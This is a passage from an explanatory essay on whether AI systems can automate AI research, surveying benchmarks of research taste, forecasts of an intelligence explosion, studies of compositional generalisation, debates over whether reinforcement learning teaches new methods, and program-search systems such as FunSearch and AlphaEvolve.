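*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes the most direct test, which covers eight open-ended problems typical of research at the leading AI companies. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every model uses the same coding agent, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

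The score measures how efficiently a researcher uses experiments. A model that reaches the same result as a human expert with half the computing power scores 2. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each problem, and the best expert attempt on each problem was the baseline. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

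Measured by the quality of their final solutions, the models improved much more slowly, with performance doubling every 14.6 months and no sudden acceleration. Their progress was more in reaching good solutions faster than in finding better ones. TasteVal also can't show whether a model would think of the right problem, because it gives the model the problem to solve. Thinking of the right problem might require an idea that existing techniques lack.

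Two other tests cover that earlier stage. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. For the question here, the test is limited because it rewards a model for having the same ideas as people, so a brilliant proposal that no human made would score badly.

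*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for random guessing. Current models seem to be worse at judging which untested ideas are promising than at learning from experiments.

But some advances don't require picking the right idea beforehand. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training many small models on different data and seeing which did best. The transformer would have been harder to find this way, because its benefits are small in experiments that use little compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software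 intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such inventions slow down AI that improves AI, but guesses that the effect is small because of how companies probably measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI has sped up AI research so far. METR estimated in November 2026 that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the previous year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so if AI made researchers four times as productive and nothing else changed, progress would only about double. A fourfold gain would also require four times as much computing power for experiments.

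Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that AI assistance may have had little to do with this acceleration. OpenAI's models had sped up by about the same amount in 2024, when the company introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning, and perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from the same technique a year later.

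### What this implies for timing

People who think existing techniques are enough, or that AI will soon find whatever is missing, tend to expect superintelligence sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so arguments like Tadepalli's could change the forecast.

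Patel changed his mind the same month. In 2025 he had argued that AI lacked the ability to keep learning on the job as a human employee does, and earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. That inference is stronger for the parts of AI research where results can be checked quickly and reliably, as they can in mathematics and on TasteVal's problems, than for inventions that show their value only in an enormous training run.

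Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast on November 27, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. In 2025 Erdil had argued that better software alone would not be enough, because AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If so, progress could be slow even if no essential idea is missing. But if Byrnes is right that little research would follow the discovery of a better learning algorithm, a missing idea could mean a long wait and then very little warning.

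## Can trained models combine skills in ways they have not seen?

Recombining known methods can be enough for superintelligence only if AI is good at recombining them. Researchers can test this by choosing skills a model certainly has and setting tasks that require an unfamiliar combination of them. Early results were discouraging.

### Multiplication as a chain of small steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew long multiplication as a graph. Each point is a number you would work out by hand, and arrows lead to it from the numbers it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49, you work out 7 × 9 = 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then you work out 7 × 4 = 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Each step is easy, so the difficulty is in combining them, and larger numbers need larger graphs.

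GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, 82% of its correct answers followed from steps with at least one mistake. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly matching patterns they had seen before.

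They also argued that errors compound with each step, as LeCun argued they do with each token. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

Their proof allows for some recovery from mistakes. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at a step and c the chance of getting back on track after going wrong. In a simplified version, the probability of being right after n steps is

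sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

which settles at c/(c + ε) as the chain gets longer. With ε at 1% and no recovery, it falls to zero. If the model also has a 9% chance per step of repairing an earlier mistake, it settles at 90%, however long the chain. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was tiny because they had in mind a model that recovers only by luck. A model that checks its work can have a much larger c.

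### What longer reasoning and tools changed

The 2023 scores are out of date. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplication problems without writing any working, but five-digit problems done this way are still too hard for leading models. Very small models do much worse. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B solved only 26.5% of three-digit problems. Across all the problem sizes they tested, its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% for random errors. The model had evidently learned parts of the calculation but could not combine them reliably.

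Written reasoning can greatly improve a model's accuracy. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested models on multiplication and required the first 15 significant digits of each product to be right. GPT-5 succeeded 14.2% of the time with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, from 20.6% to 42.2%.

The 99% calculation also wrongly assumes that errors are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, which is worse than the calculation implies. Models that reasoned before answering were less affected and could complete much longer tasks. *LEAD* (2026) reports that larger models are more accurate at each step but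 still accumulate errors, and argues that long tasks have to be broken into parts.

Tools can take over the steps entirely. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models a puzzle about a hidden rule that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The rule is a long list of terms, each of which is "on" only when certain digits are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model sees the first part of the list and 32 examples, and has to find the next term. To do this, it must calculate what the known terms contribute to each example and remove that contribution. A longer list adds steps to this calculation without making any single step harder. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

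| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 running code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

A further test with two smaller models showed why code helped. After a model had solved one step by writing a program, the researchers stopped it from running any more code and asked for the next term. It could still see the program, but it answered correctly less than 1% of the time. These models could find a method but could not reliably carry it out without running code. When they did run code, the model chose how to combine the operations and the computer only executed them. Tests of whether an AI system can recombine methods should therefore let it use its tools.

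### Joining facts without writing them down

A model can use written steps only if it knows which steps to write. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which require joining two facts. They first checked that each model knew every fact separately, and they turned written reasoning off. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, joined two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names and mixed with decoys, the same models joined up to three of them at least 94% of the time.

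The weakness seems to come from how models learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models of many designs could almost always recall a person's birth year, but most did little better than guessing when they first had to work out who the person was. Only the largest ordinary transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% accuracy.

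One possible reason is that a standard transformer has no convenient place to put the intermediate answer. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) introduced a design called Baton, which runs its calculation twice and passes the intermediate answer to the second run as if it were a written word. Baton was tested on two-step questions whose linking fact had never appeared in a two-step training question. A standard transformer answered almost none of them, while two of the three Baton variants trained only to give answers got nearly all of them right. When Baton was trained to predict every word, as language models usually are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

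An ordinary model can get the same benefit by writing "Steven Spielberg" before it looks for the birth year. This works well when the question indicates what to look up. It helps less when nobody has asked about a connection between two distant fields, because the model has to recall the relevant facts from both fields before it can write them down. This may partly answer Litt's puzzle about why systems with superhuman knowledge were not already making big discoveries.

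### New combinations, or old ones in disguise?

In many tests of recombination, a model can get answers right without combining skills, as Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or moving each one a place along the alphabet. They then tested the models on sequences missing from the training data. But different sequences can have the same effect. If you sort "cab" and then move each letter along, you get "bcd", and the other order gives the same result. A model that has learned one order can therefore get the other right by giving the same answers.

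To remove these duplicates, the researchers made a second set of tasks in which each operation replaced letters according to its own random table, so that every sequence had a different overall effect. Some models learned only from final answers, and others from the result of every step. On new sequences of two to six operations, the answer-only models scored 0%, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

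With the ordinary string operations, the answer-only models' accuracy rose from about zero to roughly 80% as the share of test sequences with a duplicate in the training data rose from 0 to 100%. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, to predict the output of real programs. The model improved substantially when the training data included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly when it didn't. Some past evidence that models recombine skills may therefore have come from test problems that looked new but were equivalent to problems in the training data.

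The step-by-step models successfully combined operations into new functions. But their accuracy dropped on sequences much longer or shorter than those in training, mainly because operations appeared in unfamiliar positions. Variety in the training data matters for images and robots too. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that image models lost 27–95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations of features, and that they needed more varied combinations, not just more pictures.

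Models can learn to combine skills after training on only a fraction of the possible combinations. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained robots on 16 of 64 possible tasks, chosen so that every pair of instruction elements appeared together in at least one task. The robots succeeded at 78.2% of the unseen tasks, almost the same as the 78.6% overall success rate after training on all 64.

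### Counting combinations of skills

These experiments work because the researchers know what the models trained on. Outsiders rarely know that about a leading language model, but they can estimate how many combinations of skills its training text could have contained. With N skills, there are about Nᵏ/k! sets of k skills, where k! is the number of ways to order a set. For 1,000 skills taken five at a time, that is 10¹⁵/120, or about 8 trillion sets.

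In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal assumed that each piece of text draws on a random combination of skills. Under this assumption, they showed that as a model predicts text better, it must also get better at combinations of skills, including many that never appeared in its training text.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) based a test, *Skill-Mix*, on the theory. They listed 101 language skills and 100 topics, picked a topic and k skills at random, and asked a model for a short text on the topic that used all k skills. When asked for a text about duelling that used a metaphor and everyday physics, among other skills, GPT-4 described victory in a "dance with steel" as certain as an object's fall.

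Their calculation for five skills runs as follows:

- After they removed the most common skills, an average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of pieces of text and an average topic in at most 0.22%.
- If skills occur independently, a piece of text has a chance of about 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹², of containing one particular set of five on one particular topic.
- A training collection of 50 billion pieces would then contain an average combination about 0.07 times, so at most 7% of the combinations could appear in it.
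- GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the combinations.

Even if GPT-4 succeeded on every combination of skills it had seen in training, at least about two-fifths of its successes were on combinations it had not seen. With six skills, the training text could contain only 0.1% of the possible combinations, but GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of those successes were on new combinations. No other model tested in 2023 produced similar evidence.

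Grading is a weak point, because GPT-4 marked its own work and each score counted the best of three attempts. Yu and colleagues found that graders favoured models from their own family. Human grading did not easily solve this, since five researchers' marks differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's. The scores also depended on the grading rules and the choice of skills. GPT-4 scored 36% for combining five skills at first, 24% once graders stopped giving credit for skills that the text mentioned by name, and 12% without the common skills.

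The calculation also uses a public text collection in place of GPT-4's secret training data, and the researchers checked the assumption that skills occur independently only for pairs of skills. If certain skills tend to occur together, the training text contained some combinations far more often than estimated. My main reservation is that a new combination need not be difficult. The rules allowed one sentence fewer than the number of skills, so a writer could give most skills their own sentence and combine only two. Using five methods in a proof is harder, because each has to supply what the next one needs.

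### Pictures made from patches

In some image models, researchers can trace almost pixel by pixel how the model recombines its training images. A diffusion model learns to make pictures by removing noise added to training images. In theory, a model that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce those images, so anything original must come from a limitation. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) identifies two limitations in a simple class of these models. The network processes each pixel using only a small neighbourhood around it, and it treats different positions in the picture largely alike. It can therefore match one patch to one training image and a distant patch to another.

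Suppose the training set contains one all-black and one all-white image, and the network generates each pixel from the three-by-three square around it. According to the theory, it can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel matches the majority colour of its square. That allows a huge number of new images, including ones with broad stripes, but rules out a lone white dot on black.

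Kamb and Ganguli predicted the images that the trained models would produce from the same starting noise, using only the training images and an adjustment for neighbourhood size. On small pictures of digits, clothes, objects and faces, their best predictions had typical r² scores of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also predicted trousers with three legs, which appear because the model determines whether each part of the picture becomes a leg without taking distant parts into account.

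This is literal recombination, but it is less informative about current language models, which use attention to connect distant parts of their input. When Kamb and Ganguli tested an image model with attention, the typical score fell to 0.77. That model often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted a patchwork, and they left the explanation to future work.

### Inferring a fact that nobody stated

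The Paris experiment that Demski cited involves more than rearranging the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. Each statement gave the hidden city's distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away, with small errors added to the distances. The model could then name the right city, without writing out any reasoning, 56% of the time on average.

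In another task, the model was trained on single coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The researchers could correctly identify the coin from the answer probabilities of 22 of the 24 trained models. When they put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it essentially failed at both the city and the coin tasks. This suggests that the trained models probably inferred the answers during training, not when they read the question.

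No single training statement identified the city or the bias, so the model could not have found either by joining stated facts. It had to find a hypothesis that accounted for many separate observations. The facts it inferred were new to it, but it already knew about Paris and about probabilities. Similarly, the participant in Fodor's example worked out what "dax" meant by using concepts she already had.

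The models were also much worse at combining the functions they had inferred. They could often state a simple hidden function, such as "add 14", after seeing only inputs and outputs. When they had to apply one inferred function to the result of another, they beat the researchers' baseline by only 6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning on basic skills, models improved little on harder tasks that also required an operation they had not practised.

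## Can trial and error teach a model a method it did not have?

Trial and error can teach a model a new method in board games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained a neural network in its Go program, AlphaGo, to predict human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players. AlphaGo then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. Another network learned to estimate which side was winning. During a match, the networks guided a search through possible continuations.

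In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it made a move that commentators at first thought was a mistake. Its network trained on human games estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a person would make that move. Someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked it about 30 times as often. AlphaGo chose it because its search and what it had learned from playing itself outweighed the patterns it had learned from people.

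Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. A search looks ahead, concentrating on the moves the network rates highly, and usually chooses a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won, which makes the next search better. AlphaZero began with random moves and within hours surpassed one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

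A pattern that helps in many positions is much closer to a new method than a single surprising move is. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it rated higher from those it rejected. They kept patterns that seemed absent from human chess but that another network could learn. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these patterns, and all four got better at solving such positions. The sample was small, though, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

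Self-play nearly always gives a program something to learn from, because one side usually wins however badly both play. Most problems lack this advantage. If a language model fails every attempt at a mathematics problem, for example, the only feedback it gets is that the attempts failed.

### Sharpening

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for training language models. The model makes, say, 16 attempts at a problem. A computer scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so training makes those two more likely and the other 14 less likely. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. So it seems this training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

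Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. Now suppose that after reinforcement learning the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% with any number of attempts. The trained model is 30 times better on a single attempt, but the base model scores higher once each gets 46 or more attempts. In this example, training has made the model far more useful, but the model solves no new problems and can no longer solve 40% of the old ones. Researchers call this sharpening, because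 training concentrates probability on solutions that the base model could already produce.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points on Minerva, one of the six sets. Programming problems and questions about pictures gave similar results. In one training run, the model's single-attempt accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell.

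They contrasted this with distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model stayed ahead of its base model at every k they tested, so small models can acquire new ways of reasoning from a teacher. But the teacher, DeepSeek's R1, had gained much of its skill from reinforcement learning, so the distillation result doesn't show whether trial and error taught R1 anything new.

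### Lucky guesses and the number of attempts

A model that gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts may not know how to solve it. One of the six problem sets came from the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of easier word problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. On the AIME, it had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The programming results also count against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. So guessing probably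 doesn't explain the pattern at a few hundred attempts, though it could matter a great deal at several thousand.

Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. Base models tend to write long, unfocused answers, so a fixed limit cuts off more of their solutions than of the trained models'. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports that tight limits can create or hide a crossover between the two curves. It also tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a generous limit. For two models with 1.5 billion parameters, the base version still overtook the trained version, but the effect was small. For two models with 7 billion parameters, it found no reliable sign that training had reduced their abilities.

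Saying that a base model "could already" solve a problem is also misleading. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. With unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof, as would a blind search through combinations. A more useful test is whether training makes the model find solutions it would not otherwise have found in any practical number of attempts. By that standard, sharpening can be a large change. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a billion attempts to once in ten has, for practical purposes, gained an ability.

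### Longer training

One reply to the sceptics was that the models they tested had too little training. A team at Nvidia developed ProRL, a method that runs reinforcement learning for much longer. Training penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, and ProRL regularly resets that reference model so that learning can continue. The team reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

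Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, later checked the results problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. In a typical case, the models had to colour a network of points so that no two connected points shared a colour. On a hard version, ProRL solved 96% of the problems in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved them all. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

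Overall, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed at 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Two models with 14 billion parameters changed much less, gaining 8 and 16 problems and losing 23 each. The starting model may have solved some of the lost problems only by guessing. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts at each, and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. That many random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer to any given problem.

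Longer training added only a few solutions. The tests mostly used ordinary problems, and the starting model could already solve most of the ones within reach. To find out whether training can teach a new method, researchers need problems that require one.

### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such problems from 25 simple operations on strings of letters. One operation removes vowels and another removes repeated neighbouring letters. Applying them in that order turns "banana" into "bnn" and then "bn", while the reverse order gives "bnn". The researchers gave the operations meaningless names, such as "func_16", and first taught an 8-billion-parameter model what each one did. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested whether the model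 could combine operations it had not practised combining.

After this training, accuracy on combinations of three operations rose from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single operations barely helped with combinations. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the two-operation problems did not help much either, and accuracy on three operations never rose above 2.6%.

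The pass@k results depended on difficulty. On easy problems, the starting model caught up with the trained model when given more attempts, as in the sceptics' experiments. On combinations of five operations, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the sceptics had mostly used problems that base models could already solve, so models could do well in training without learning much that was new.

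The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. One model had learned the basic steps of Countdown but had practised combining operations only on strings. It solved 35% of three-number problems, compared with about 17% without that practice. A model that had never learned the basic steps failed completely.

The main weakness is that the model had already read an enormous amount of text, including computer code that applies one function to the result of another. Training may have revived an existing ability to combine functions rather than created a new ability. Two later studies suggest this explanation. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve longer ones, but models that knew only the separate skills did not improve. *Irreducible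 Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and concluded that the ability to combine steps came from worked examples. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability but did not extend it.

### Finding shortcuts

The best way to determine what a model had already learned is to control all its training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch only on rules for rewriting strings. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The training text showed only one rule at a time.

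Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter. The researchers limited the length of its answers, so it didn't have room to apply the rules one by one on harder problems. On the two hardest levels, the original model failed all 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

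The researchers could check every step the model wrote, so they could see how it improved. It first became better at applying single rules, and only later began to merge them. By the end, most of its shortcuts were ones it had used before. Training that only imitated successful attempts also produced many shortcuts, but a large share of them were invalid. For example, an invalid shortcut might appear in one of four successful attempts and in six of twelve failed ones. Imitation copies it along with the rest of the successful attempt. GRPO makes it less likely, because it appears in a larger share of the failures.

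These shortcuts are small-scale versions of the bundled concept that cut the five-step search from 32 years to 17 minutes. Each one is plainly a recombination of known rules, and it replaces several steps and shortens many solutions. But reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts when the original training text seldom showed one reduction following another, even if the text contained as many reductions overall.

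Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. It also used a simplification that training had never required. "Exactly one of Y and Y is true" is always false, so "X, or exactly one of Y and Y" is just X. The model applied this correctly in seven of the nine circuits where the researchers tested it.

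### Learning from partial success

If a model never succeeds, GRPO has nothing to reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with a set of programming problems called DELTA. One part is based on a computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen it in training. In one family of problems, the factory had to accept only tapes containing a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems in 128 attempts.

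As expected, rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. That helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 training steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for another 450 steps. Then its success rate suddenly rose, and it ended near 100%.

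This is the clearest case of a language model learning to solve a whole class of problems that it could not solve before. The model needed partial credit, which, like the visible marks halfway through the 100-choice search, guided it to a point where complete solutions were no longer extremely rare. The approach isn't reliable. On a harder family of factory problems, the model's partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and it never solved one.

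### Extending, combining and changing strategy

The same group had earlier made *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematics problems based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on one type of problem and tested them on another. The exploratory tests used harder versions of the training problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure instead of an eight-sided one. The compositional tests combined two skills that the model had practised separately.

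Transformative tests made the practised strategy useless or very slow. In one, the model practised listing cases one at a time to count the words that a few letters can make. It then had to count the words of length n made from three letters, with no letter appearing more than n − 1 times. Listing cases soon becomes impractical as n grows. It is easier to take all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that break the limit by repeating a single letter throughout. This gives 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for five-letter words.

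DELTA includes similar tests, in which the model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. The results after reinforcement learning were:

| Kind of test | OMEGA (mathematics) | DELTA (bouncing balls) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Large gains on slightly harder problems, little on much harder ones | 50–75% on slightly harder problems, under 10% on the hardest |
| Compositional | Little or no improvement | 60–70%, up from almost zero |
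| Transformative | Often 0% | Almost zero |

The compositional results may differ because of their subjects. A programmer can often combine two parts of a simulation by putting one beside the other, but combining two mathematical techniques may require a further idea. Another explanation, from Yuan and colleagues, is that OMEGA's training never rewarded models for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* supports this explanation. It reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

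The transformative results are the strongest evidence against trial and error teaching new methods, but they show less than their name suggests. OMEGA tested whether models would switch to counting everything and subtracting the exceptions after 1,000 practice problems that had rewarded a different strategy. That technique is standard in schools, and the models had almost certainly read about it. In one case, training lowered accuracy on unusual problems about the rank of a matrix from 70% to about 40%. The results are good evidence that narrow practice makes a model rigid, but weak evidence about whether a model with more varied training could invent a strategy.

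### Results from 2026

Newer studies have not settled the dispute, but they have made it clearer when each result appears. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found almost pure sharpening in a model with 14 billion parameters. Averaged over six tests, reinforcement learning raised its success on one attempt from 37.7% to 54.6%, but both versions solved 77.4% of the problems when given 64 attempts at each. The trained model also varied its first calculation much less. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern with factual questions. Reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling facts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. One would expect this, since trial and error mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already read.

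Results were different in competitive programming. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that, after being trained to write solutions, a model solved about 73% of problems within 256 attempts, up from 57–59%. An earlier stage, which trained the model to check solutions, had made single attempts more successful without increasing the share it could eventually solve.

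Part of the sharpening may come from the training algorithm. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO did worse than its base model at 512 attempts. When trained with an algorithm that makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't directly promote right ones, it did better than the base model, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Discouraging failures leaves more alternatives open than promoting the first solution that works, which can crowd out others.

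The models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters where a size is reported, far fewer than the leading systems are thought to have. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for them. The small-model results show that reinforcement learning can produce new methods when the problems require them, the model already has the component skills, and the reward reflects some progress. They don't show how often this happens when a company trains a model on millions of varied problems.

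### Searching over programs

A system can also find new methods by trial and error without retraining its language model. FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, works in a loop. The system gives its language model a couple of the best programs found so far, and the model writes a new version. The system then runs and scores the new program, and keeps it if it scores well. The loop may repeat millions of times.

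One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three of them lying on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. It searches for programs that build solutions, so people can read how a solution works. On a related problem, researchers noticed an unexpected symmetry in one of the programs and used it to narrow later searches, which found better results.

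DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses stronger language models and can change entire programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best previous method that also works for larger tables split into blocks took 49, by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice. TTT-Discover, from 2026, combines the two kinds of trial and error by updating the model with reinforcement learning while it searches for a solution to a single problem.

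The pass@k dispute doesn't set a limit on such systems, because pass@k measures independent attempts, while the loop builds each attempt on earlier successes. If each change improves the score, the system can keep it and move on to the next, which reduces the work just as checking each step did in the five-step search. The loop can arrive at a program that nobody has written before even when the model proposes ordinary changes.

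For the same reason, the loop depends heavily on the score. A set of 500 points is measurably better than a set of 496, but most conjectures have no such scale. A nearly correct proof usually fails the checker just as a hopeless one does, unless a person or the model can divide it into lemmas that a computer can check separately.

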